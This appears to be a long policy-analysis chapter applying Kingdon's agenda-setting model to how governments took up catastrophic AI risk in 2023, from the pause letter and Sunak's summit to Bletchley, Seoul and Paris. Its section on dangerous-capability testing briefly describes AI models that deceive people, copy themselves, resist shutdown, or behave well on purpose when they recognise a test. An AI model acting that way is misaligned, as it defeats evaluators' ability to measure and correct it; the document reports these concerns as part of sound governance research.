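The pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in late March, was the first large public warning after ChatGPT. The institute's Max Tegmark had briefed diplomats in 2015. The Jerusalem Post reported that Elon Musk and more than 1,000 technology figures backed the letter's demand for a six-month halt to developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest. The letter warned of misinformation but also of machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" humans.

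Within weeks of the letter, twelve Members of the European Parliament (2023), all working on the EU's AI legislation, asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to convene a "high-level global Summit" on the subject. They warned that inaction could widen the gap between AI's development and "our ability to steer it", which is close to a warning about loss of control. They shared the letter's concern but did not adopt its call for a pause. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the signatories, called the proposed pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but still another signal, according to Fox News.

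The letter therefore meets all three tests for these twelve people, but its wider effect is doubtful. The G7's digital ministers met a month after it appeared and left the main risk it described off their list, and neither Biden nor von der Leyen convened the summit.

Hinton's case is harder to judge. His research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, and he said he had left Google to talk freely about the dangers. Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, notes that nearly every talk he has given since has been titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" News of his departure broke the day after the Takasaki meeting, so it cannot have influenced the ministers. It could have added to the leaders' greater urgency in Hiroshima, but if his warning had been the reason, they would probably have added something about it to the topics. The British summit announcement and Guterres's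 remarks in June and July don't mention him by name. He may have mattered more as a prominent signatory of the statement that followed.

On 24 May, four days after the Hiroshima communiqué, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies then building the most advanced models. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Although the mention of existential threats is brief and comes last in the list, it matters because it predates the best-known warning of the year by six days.

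That warning was a single sentence published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit. It called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and the three executives who had just met Sunak.

Officials quickly cited the statement. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which announced the summit on 7 June, referred to the previous week's warning that AI could "endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". Five days later Guterres said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously". The statement did not, however, introduce the idea to Downing Street.

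Guterres was more guarded than the press coverage suggested. Massoud (2023) reported in the Emirati newspaper *The National* that Guterres had warned of a threat comparable to nuclear war. In the transcript of the briefing, which he had called to discuss hatred and lies online, he attributes that view to the experts and then says that generative AI must not distract people from the damage digital technology is already doing. By July he had gone a little further, telling the Security Council that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" and saying himself that AI was a long-term global risk of the kind the UN Charter obliges states to reduce together.

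The governments at the meeting said less about catastrophe. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises Britain's concept note for the meeting, which named disinformation, cyberattacks and the design of bioweapons. In the United Nations' official account, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, the clearest warning of extinction came from an invited scientist, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that nobody had yet given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humans". Mozambique's minister spoke of potentially catastrophic outcomes, but the American delegate talked about misinformation and malicious cyber operations, and Brazil's about human control of weapons.

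The Council deals with war and peace, so delegates unsurprisingly emphasised the risks closest to that work. The same thing had happened to the UN briefing in 2015. But in 2023 the Secretary-General raised the danger himself, in a formal meeting about AI.

### What the sense of crisis changed in Britain

The British government's approach changed considerably in ten weeks. Its white paper of 29 March dealt with regulating the use of AI. On 7 June it proposed an international meeting on the risks of AI, "including frontier systems" (the most advanced models). It wanted countries to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks.

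Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the shift in British policy to ideas. She finds that the release of generative models set off widespread concern about existential threats, and that the government changed course in response to a perceived crisis and to a description of AI as a threat to all humanity. This fits both the sequence of events and the multiple streams model, in which problems depend on interpretation. Britain had no AI disaster that spring, so the shift must have been caused mainly by the perception of a crisis.

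It is harder to establish how much of the change was due to the perception of crisis. Sunak had other reasons to want a summit. A study of one country can show that officials adopted the language of threat when they changed the policy, but it can't easily show what they would have done if they hadn't perceived a crisis.

Cheung also argues that the ability to set the digital agenda is becoming a distinct form of power. In 2023 much of that power lay with AI companies, whose executives had released the products that caused the alarm and then helped to explain what the alarm was about. Cheung's earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), cites one sceptic, the technology critic Meredith Whittaker, who asked why developers who thought their work so dangerous did not simply stop. Cheung was more concerned about present harms, such as publishers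 replacing editors with AI, and thought that warnings of humanity's end should not distract from them. In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT had created an opening for several competing problems at once.

### What the host governments wanted

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 by rotation. It had last been chair in 2016, when digital ministers met in Takamatsu and the group, by its own account, started an international discussion of AI principles. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications traces the G7's discussions of the digital economy to that meeting. AI would therefore have been part of Japan's programme in 2023 even if no one had released a chatbot, although one of Japan's main aims in Takasaki was to ease the flow of data across borders. In Hiroshima, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida presented secure data flows as a way to make AI "human-centric and trustworthy", according to the news report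 *G-7 Leaders Agree to Set Up 'Hiroshima Process' to Govern AI*.

The G7 could respond within six months of ChatGPT's release partly because ministers already had a meeting scheduled, a set of principles and a habit of discussing AI together. Their earlier work also helped shape the response, since a forum that had spent seven years on trust, data and standards was likely to treat generative AI as a continuation of that work.

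Britain had no such forum to chair, and it had left the EU, the largest one nearby. In its summit announcement, the government presented leaving as an advantage that "allows us to act more quickly and agilely". Much of the rest of the announcement was about investment. The government pointed out that AI contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people, that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened London offices, and that the American data company Palantir would base its European AI work in Britain. It made the announcement on the day Sunak met Biden at the White House.

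Outside observers also thought Britain was looking for a role. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government in London, Gill says that a flexible alternative to a "rules-bound EU" was just what Britain would want to offer after Brexit. He suspects that Sunak was also thinking of his legacy, since voters were unlikely to notice the summit. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) describes Britain as trying to act as a broker between the United States, China, the EU and the companies.

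Chatham House also reports that when Britain announced the summit, some people objected that it added another process to a crowded field. The G7 was already discussing generative AI, UNESCO and the OECD had their principles, and the EU was writing a law. None of these forums had made the danger from the most advanced models its specialty. This may help explain the choice of subject, because a government looking for a distinctive role had a reason to choose catastrophic risk even if it was only moderately worried about it. Concern and ambition could both have been genuine, and the published record doesn't show which came first.

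The US government was mainly interested in the companies, most of which were American. Biden met leading firms on 4 May to stress their responsibility for making AI systems safe and trustworthy, as the American delegate later reminded the Security Council. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven of them, which it could obtain without waiting for Congress. Biden and Sunak had also agreed to coordinate on AI when they met in June. That gave some weight to the planned summit, though it was still Britain's initiative.

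Public opinion changed over the same months. Pew Research Center surveys found that 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life in December 2022, about the same as a year earlier. Eight months later, the figure was 52%. This increase probably made it safer for politicians to pay attention to AI. But the second survey took place after the Security Council meeting, so it is not evidence that the public became concerned before officials did, and a question about daily life is a poor measure of fear of extinction.

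### Was it a problem window or a political window?

A political window needs a change of government or national mood, and neither Japan nor the United States changed its government in these months. Sunak became Britain's prime minister in October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's release, but he didn't take up the issue for seven months, so his arrival probably didn't open the window. The mood was shifting, but ChatGPT was the most obvious reason.

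For AI in general, a problem window is the better description. The window opened for many governments at once, including those whose domestic politics had hardly changed, and officials from several of these governments named ChatGPT or generative AI as the reason.

For catastrophic risk, the answer is more mixed. The problem became harder to dismiss because leading developers vouched for it, but only governments with a political reason to use their warning made much use of it. The United Arab Emirates' minister told the Security Council that there was a brief window of opportunity in which "key stakeholders are willing to unite". In Kingdon's model, that willingness belongs to the politics stream. The product and the experts' warnings supplied the problem, and which governments took it up depended on which were looking for a role.

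The Security Council's presidency, which rotates monthly among its fifteen members, also mattered. Britain's turn came in July 2023, and its ambassador listed AI alongside Ukraine and sexual violence in conflict in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*. Its previous turn had been in April 2022, before ChatGPT. The Council had held meetings in 2021 and 2022 on cybersecurity, technology in peacekeeping, and technology and security, so it might well have taken up AI eventually. The rotation let Britain raise it there within weeks of announcing the summit, as part of what Security Council Report calls a broader British campaign.

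This fits poorly with the idea of separate streams. The companies that released the products also employed many of the people who vouched for the danger, and their chief executives discussed it with a head of government. The engineers in the invented example of the dams had not caused the burst, but in 2023 some of the same people were behind both the products and the warnings, so it was less of a coincidence that attention and alarm arrived together.

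### Without the letters, or without Sunak

Official attention to catastrophe rose only when there was both ChatGPT and a mass warning, though the historical comparison is rough. The open letter that Musk and Hawking signed in 2015 came before ChatGPT, and such warnings hardly appeared in American policy documents. From December 2022 to late March 2023, ChatGPT was available but there was no mass warning, and the G7's plans in April still looked much like a response to the product alone.

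The comparison is loose. The 2015 letter mainly asked for research, and the 2023 statement was harder to dismiss because its signatories included the heads of the companies building the systems. Four months is also a short time for governments to react. But the pattern suggests that neither a product nor a warning was enough to open the window by itself.

If the pause letter alone had not appeared, the twelve European politicians might not have called for a summit in April, but the G7 would probably have acted as it did. Britain would probably still have announced its summit if the extinction statement alone had been missing. Sunak had discussed existential threats before the statement appeared. The eight days between the statement and the announcement were also very little time to conceive a global summit and coordinate the news with a visit to Washington, though this was not impossible,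 since the announcement gave no date or venue beyond "this autumn". The UN would have lost more, because Guterres relied on the developers' authority both times he raised the subject and would have had less to cite without a public statement.

Without any of the public warnings, including Hinton's, the AI companies could still have made their case in private, but a prime minister who called a summit on human extinction with no famous scientists supporting him would have risked ridicule. The most likely result would have been a British summit on AI with safety as one of several themes.

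Without Sunak, governments would still have held talks on AI in 2023. The Hiroshima process was under way before Britain announced anything, Guterres was planning an advisory body, and the EU was negotiating its law. It is much less likely that any of these would have focused on catastrophic risk, since none had done so by June. Someone else might have hosted a summit, as the European politicians had proposed, but the two leaders they asked had shown no sign of taking it up, and Biden was concentrating on the companies. A different British prime minister would have had the same turn chairing the Security Council and the same AI companies in London, and might have wanted the same role after Brexit. But that prime minister would also have had to decide, within a few months, that human extinction was a suitable subject for a summit.

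## Who joined the streams in 2023, and which solutions got through?

When Britain announced its AI safety summit in June 2023, it had little for other governments to agree to. By the evening of 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States had each announced an institute to test AI models, and nine companies had said they would let governments examine their next models before release.

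A person is more likely to have had influence if they had a proposal before governments wanted one, tied it to the alarm about AI in spring 2023, and could reach someone in office. Attending the summit or liking its results is poor evidence of influence.

### The people who had something to propose

The idea of testing models for dangerous abilities has the best-documented origins. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set it out in May in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and thanked the participants in two discussions held in February, a month before GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies whose chief executives met Sunak in May. The others came from universities and non-profits, including two British ones, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR).

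Two more papers followed in July. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) worked out how a government could regulate the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compared four kinds of international body in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Seven people co-wrote both the testing paper and the regulation paper, and Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind worked on all three. They belonged to a small community of the kind Kingdon described, in which specialists try out ideas on each other over lunch.

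Two of these authors later helped run initiatives that came out of the Bletchley summit. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who worked on the first and third papers, chaired the scientific report that governments commissioned there. AISI, the British institute, says that Jade Leung, who worked on the first two papers and was then at OpenAI, is now its vice-chair. These appointments don't prove that the papers persuaded anyone, but there is some evidence of how Bengio became involved. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Emran Mian, a senior official in Britain's technology department, told MPs that the government got to know Bengio through an advisory board. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had built that board as chair of a new government taskforce on AI.

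Matt Clifford, another investor, had helped to design the taskforce in the spring of 2023. TIME reports that it copied Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, so the pandemic had provided a template as well as an argument for preparing. He knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally and thought he could connect them with a government that had no established way of talking to them. He later led the summit negotiations. Shortly before the summit, he wrote that he hoped it would be a "catalytic moment" for building governments' own expertise in AI safety.

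Of all these people, Clifford comes closest to Kingdon's policy entrepreneur. His favoured solution was expertise inside government, and he used the alarm and then the summit to advance it. But he started work on the summit only about ten weeks before it took place, so he did not secure its announcement in that role. In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, he gives Sunak much of the credit for what happened in 2023, because the prime minister thought there was little time to act and that Britain was nimble enough to do so. Clifford has reasons to be generous to Sunak, who appointed him envoy, but Sunak could commit money and invite heads of government, which none of the advisers could do.

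The companies brought their models, which governments could not test without the companies' consent. In June three leading developers agreed to give the taskforce early access. Politicians also listened to company leaders. Clifford told ChinaTalk that DeepMind's presence in London had been very significant because it gave ministers access to people like its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, both testified to the US Senate in favour of licensing.

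It is easier to find evidence that policy institutes tried to influence policy than that they succeeded. CLTR's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a briefing written with the research centre CETaS, told ministers that Britain was "inadequately resilient" to AI risks. It recommended assessing systems before their release and exploring licensing, and it presented the coming summit as the chance to act. The briefing combined a problem, a solution and a political opportunity, but this doesn't show that any minister acted because of it. The Tony Blair Institute similarly urged Britain to lead the world on a framework for safe AI.

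The campaign groups contributed mostly to the problem stream. The Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction contained no policy proposal, and governments did not take up the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for.

### How the tests were supposed to work

Shevlane and colleagues proposed two kinds of test. The first would measure a model's abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, helping somebody build a weapon, deceiving people or copying itself onto other machines. The second would measure its tendencies, such as resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it did not behave as intended.

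Developers would then use the results to make decisions about training, release and security. A developer that saw worrying signs in a smaller model could delay training the larger one. Before release, it could add safeguards, restrict access, or withhold the model. It would report its findings to outsiders and protect a dangerous model against theft. Outside researchers and auditors would run their own tests, since a company has an interest in seeing its models pass.

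By "extreme", the researchers meant damage such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Such damage falls far short of human extinction, which probably helped politically, since an official worried about terrorists and a scientist worried about losing control of AI could support the same tests.

ARC Evals, a team at a Californian non-profit, had already done a little of this testing. It had checked whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude could spread and sustain themselves, before their wider release. But Shevlane and colleagues warned that testers would miss dangers they hadn't thought of, that a model that recognised a test might behave well on purpose, and that officials might trust a good result too much. They expected the second kind of test to be the hardest to build.

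### Six proposals and Kingdon's tests

The table applies four of Kingdon's tests to the six main proposals. The fifth, public acceptance, doesn't distinguish them well, because Pew's finding that most Americans had become more concerned than excited about AI could have supported any of them.

| Proposal | Feasible in 2023? | Acceptable to governments and specialists? | Cost | Willing politicians? | Result at the summit |
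|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by government institutes | Partly | Yes | £100 million over two financial years in Britain | Yes | Institutes in Britain and the United States |
| Voluntary commitments by companies | Yes | Yes | Low, and companies could withdraw | Yes | Nine companies agreed to testing |
| Scientific report | Yes, though research was thin | Yes | A small secretariat | Yes | Governments agreed to support it |
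| Licensing of developers or models | Doubtful | Disputed | New laws, and delays for developers | Some | Put off |
| International agency on the nuclear model | Doubtful | Disputed | A treaty and outside monitoring | Few | None |
| Pause in training | Doubtful | Mostly not | Lost growth and advantage | Hardly any | None |

A table like this can easily become circular, because anyone who knows that licensing failed will find reasons why it was bound to. This risk is smaller here because advocates wrote down the main difficulties in July, before governments had decided anything. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough to use in regulation, and a licensing authority can't work without knowing whom to license. They also said that models already in use did not yet appear to have the dangerous capabilities they feared, so a minister would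 have had to put a burden on companies because of models that did not exist.

Licensing had more political support than its reputation suggests. Besides Altman and Matheny, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported it and included it in their joint framework for an AI law. But many regulators in Britain and the United States said they needed no new powers, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Governments also wanted the industry to grow, as they had in 2016.

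As models for the agency, Ho and colleagues looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and to the body that sets safety standards for civil aviation. Both precedents supported the idea that an international body could supervise a dangerous technology. But the researchers doubted that such a body could keep its standards up to date with AI, were unsure what would make states join, and thought adequate monitoring "across major geopolitical divides" would be highly difficult. At Bletchley, South Korea's science minister still called for an AI organisation under the UN. Researchers were still working on incentives for states to join two years later, when *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggested barring states from importing advanced chips unless they had certified rules for frontier AI.

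The pause failed to persuade even people who shared the worry behind it, such as Dragoş Tudorache, and it had the same verification problem as earlier proposals for a halt. In the testing paper, Shevlane and colleagues propose a conditional version, in which a developer should pause a training run if the test results are bad enough. This was much easier to accept than a general halt because it leaves the decision with the developer and depends on evidence about one model.

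Bletchley's scientific report was a reduced version of the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues had described. The commission would have established what experts agreed on, as the UN's climate science panel does. Ho and colleagues expected politicisation and the small amount of existing research to cause problems. The Bletchley report avoided some of these problems because it would only summarise existing research, with no new findings or policy recommendations. It was to be written in six months, with advice from academics nominated by the governments.

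Governments also slimmed down the proposals in the other two papers, a process Kingdon described. Shevlane and colleagues had asked policymakers to track dangerous capabilities, invest in testing, require outside audits and write the tests into regulation. The summit led to funding for the first two and left the last two for later. Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards, reporting to regulators and a way of enforcing compliance, possibly by licensing. They had said that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, but it was most of what governments got for the time being.

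Kingdon's tests leave out who had the power to approve each solution, which may have mattered as much here. Sunak could set up an institute without passing a law, and a chief executive could make a promise on the spot. Licensing needed legislation, and an international agency needed a treaty. The summit came only five months after it was announced, so even a well-defined licensing scheme with a popular minister behind it would not have been ready by November.

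### Two summits at Bletchley

The British government chose its guests to make the meeting different from existing ones. About 150 people came, from governments, companies, universities and civil society. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* points out that nine of the countries, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI.

Inviting China was unpopular with some people in Sunak's own party. Clifford went to Beijing to prepare and found the Chinese side more willing to talk than anyone had expected. Researchers there sorted the risks into much the same categories as Western specialists did, including AI systems that copy themselves. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the timing had helped, because American export controls on chips had left China feeling far behind. A few months later its confidence was returning, and he wasn't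 sure the same declaration would have been possible by May 2024. If he is right, there was a second, shorter window within the first, for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

Clifford described the summit as having two layers, a thin one for everybody and a thicker one among Western governments and their partners. The declaration was the thin layer. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported two weeks before the summit that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept the words "catastrophic harm". The signatories accepted nearly that wording in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where they see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also name "unintended issues of control relating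 to alignment with human intent" as a possible source of substantial risk.

The declaration's reference to control is enough to count it as attention to catastrophic AI risk. The word "catastrophic" is less useful, because the declaration does not define it. The signatories are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and the declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". According to CSIS, the summit's summary of its discussion about losing control described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and as posing no existential risk. Much the same had happened in Cancún to the warnings about mass migration.

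The declaration created no legal obligations, as Clifford told MPs. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop their own policies in light of it, and to meet again in 2024.

The more substantial agreement came on the second day, when Sunak chaired a session for the G7 countries, a few partners including Singapore, South Korea and Australia, and nine companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French firm Mistral and Elon Musk's X. The companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. China's minister was in a separate session on the scientific report. Clifford said this was because Chinese and Western companies had separate customers and such intrusive testing depended on security cooperation, not because of any quarrel.

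When MPs asked how firm the testing agreement was, Clifford replied that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Governments would get access to a model in the form the public would use, without the underlying files. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, judged the progress limited but meaningful and noted that there were few details about the testing.

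The way Clifford justified all this to MPs shows how the streams came together. He said OpenAI was rumoured to have spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and he expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models they would release in 2024. More spending had reliably produced more capable systems, but nobody could predict which new abilities would appear. Officials had lacked even a rough measure of approaching danger. Training budgets now gave them one, and the expected release of the next models gave them a deadline.

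He then explained that the state had to be involved because companies did not know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them, and competition would push them to release early. Testing by a government institute followed naturally from that description of the problem. A different description, for instance that a few firms had too much power, would have led to a different solution.

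Britain's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which was promised the same level of funding until the end of the decade. It was to test models, do research and share information. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on 1 November. It was part of the agency that writes technical standards, and its job was to turn an existing framework for managing AI risk into practical guidance. The two institutes were the strongest sign of attention because they were standing bodies with staff, but they belonged to national governments. At the international level, the summit led to plans for a report and two more meetings, in South Korea and France.

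Governments had discussed going further. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists ideas that participants put off to later summits. Several wanted the voluntary commitments to have a legal footing eventually. At least one suggested that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, a form of licensing. These ideas had at least reached heads of government and ministers, so the summit also did some softening up.

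### The same week in Washington and the G7

Bletchley was the last of three announcements in four days. On 30 October the G7 published principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of the process its leaders had begun in Hiroshima. The same day, President Biden signed a long executive order on AI.

The order was the only one of the three with legal force. Lang (2023) explains in *AI governance on a global stage* that it required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the results of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Using a computing threshold avoided the problem of definition that Anderljung and colleagues had admitted to, although Lang warns that a fixed number may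 soon be out of date. Reporting was also one of Anderljung and colleagues' three building blocks, but this doesn't show that the White House got the idea from them.

The G7 covers more subjects in its code, including human rights, diversity and democracy, and asks developers to manage risks throughout a system's life. A policymaker involved in several of the talks told CSIS that binding international rules were unlikely soon and that the code was meant to establish a common language first.

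All three texts relied on testing in some form, which suggests that the idea was already well established among officials and would have got through without Bletchley. But rival powers could not have issued a joint statement on catastrophe through the G7, which did not include China, or through the order, which was a national measure.

### Did companies and advocates narrow the agenda?

In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane (2024) critically examined the Hiroshima process, the OECD's reports on generative AI and the Bletchley summit. She found that a few developed countries dominated and that they treated AI mostly as a set of risks to manage, paying little attention to what the technology was for or who should decide that. She calls this a "governance fix", by analogy with the technological fix, in which engineers offer a quick technical answer to a social problem. Although the public uses generative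 AI widely, only a few experts govern it. She would prefer the public to help set the technology's direction and governments to use their power to counterbalance the large companies.

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues make the related complaint that officials spoke of a turning point in history but then produced voluntary commitments and light-touch institutes. In their view, talk of unforeseen capabilities and testing left little room to ask who controls the technology and who gains from it.

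There is decent evidence that access was unequal. Company employees wrote much of the testing proposal, and their heads discussed the danger with Sunak before the summit existed. CSIS reports that most of the civil society organisations in London that week met at the British Library because they weren't invited to the summit. Sunak interviewed Musk in public on the evening of the second day. Gill, who thought the summit had achieved its aims, was uncomfortable that Sunak did not challenge Musk's predictions and that he sought Musk's approval for inviting China.

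Mian told MPs that people had "massively oversold" the division between civil society groups worried about the present and companies worried about extinction. The government had published a list of the civil society groups that attended, and he said they did not all fall on one side. The Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute had also held discussions beforehand. This answers the claim that nobody else was consulted, but not Ulnicane's point that consulting more experts is not the same as involving the public.

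It is harder to show that companies got the outcome they wanted. The agreement suited them, since they could leave it whenever they liked. But OpenAI had publicly supported licensing, and governments did not adopt it. Even so, Altman may have expected the proposal to fail, or a licence might have hurt smaller rivals more. Company influence could explain the result, but so could the short timetable, because voluntary measures were the only ones that so many governments could agree on in five months. The Bletchley outcome fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. A better test would be a measure that governments could easily have adopted but dropped because companies objected. The published record of the summit shows no such measure.

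The summit's narrow subject was also partly deliberate. British officials justified the summit by arguing that the G7, the OECD and others already dealt with the rest of AI policy, which implied that a broad agenda would duplicate their work. This argument is reasonable only if the other forums were getting as much political attention, and in November 2023 they were not.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

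The sharpest criticism is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in mid-2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Harris made the point more gently in her London speech, asking "is that not existential for him?" about an elderly man thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes this argument step by step. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk, and extra investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with bias or fraud. Another version is based on the prominence of technology executives. They may well prefer to regulate themselves, but they also worry about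 immediate harms that damage their brands.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias, and a third about benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

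The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones.

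Worry about one AI danger doesn't seem to use up worry about another, and the same was mostly true of COVID-19 and climate change. But the participants in these experiments read a few headlines once, and they gave up nothing by worrying about everything. A ministry has limited staff and a summit has two days, so attention to one danger may leave less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

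The evidence from Bletchley is mixed. Its main subject was frontier risk, and participants disagreed about which dangers should come first. Yet one discussion covered bias and other social harms, and Clifford told MPs that the new institute had demonstrated at the summit how a model gave less ambitious advice when a user appeared to be working class. In the declaration, governments also mention fairness, privacy and bias before catastrophe. Work on present harms continued elsewhere, including in talks on the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights.

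A House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, argues that a focus on immediate harms also doesn't adequately describe what AI could do to the global South. It gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was already doing damage before large language models arrived.

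## Does the model predict lasting attention, and has attention lasted?

The governments at Bletchley promised to meet again in 2024, but Kingdon's model gives little reason to expect lasting attention. He listed five reasons windows close. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem after passing a law or making some other decision. They may try to act, fail, and refuse to spend more time or political capital on the subject. The event that opened the window may fade. The people whose arrival opened it may leave. Or nobody may have a solution to offer, so attention moves to a problem that has one.

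A researcher can use these five reasons to explain almost any loss of attention after the fact. The list becomes a test only if each reason leads to a forecast that could turn out wrong. Two other works on attention help because they also cover what remains after attention has gone.

### What a burst of attention leaves behind

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage cycle of public attention. At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which also becomes confident of a quick solution. Next, people learn what a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Interest then declines as some people lose heart and others get bored. Finally the problem enters "a prolonged limbo", in which it gets less attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

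Downs expected a problem in limbo to get more attention on average than it had before its discovery, because the agencies and programmes that governments create when attention peaks usually survive. He thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if powerful groups gained from its causes, and if it was too dull to hold an audience. Catastrophic AI risk had the first two features in 2023, since nobody had suffered a catastrophe and the companies and governments developing AI expected to gain a lot from it. The risk was not dull, but it produced few events for the news to report.

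Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave more weight to institutions in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). One of their main cases is civilian nuclear power. In 1946, amid enthusiasm for atomic energy, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee to oversee it. Both promoted nuclear power for decades, mostly with little public scrutiny. A short burst of attention can therefore affect policy long after it ends, and the institutions it creates tend to preserve the view of the problem that prevailed when they began.

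The table turns these ideas into forecasts about catastrophic AI risk after Bletchley.

| Idea | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The problem seems dealt with | Governments treat the 2023 institutes and promises as enough | They ask for stronger measures |
| Effort fails | Advocates give up after a defeat | They come back with another proposal |
| The event fades | Governments mention catastrophe less as ChatGPT becomes ordinary | They mention it as often without a new shock |
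| Key people leave | Attention falls after elections in Britain and the United States | It falls earlier, or survives the elections |
| No solution is available | Governments drop the questions that specialists can't answer | They settle those questions |
| Downs's cycle | Attention falls but stays above its level before 2023 | It disappears, or never falls |
| Institutions remain | Bodies founded in 2023 keep working on the risk and affect the next burst | They close or change the subject |

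### From Seoul to New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds of their own before the following summit. The dangers they had in mind included models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves.

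This clearly counts as attention to catastrophic AI risk, and it went further than Bletchley on thresholds. But China did not sign the ministers' statement, and the hosts had added innovation and inclusivity to the summit's themes.

France then held an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations signed a statement on making AI inclusive and sustainable. It covered access, jobs, energy use and trust, with only a brief mention of the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. It contained none of the thresholds that ministers had agreed to work on, and no reference to catastrophic harm or loss of control.

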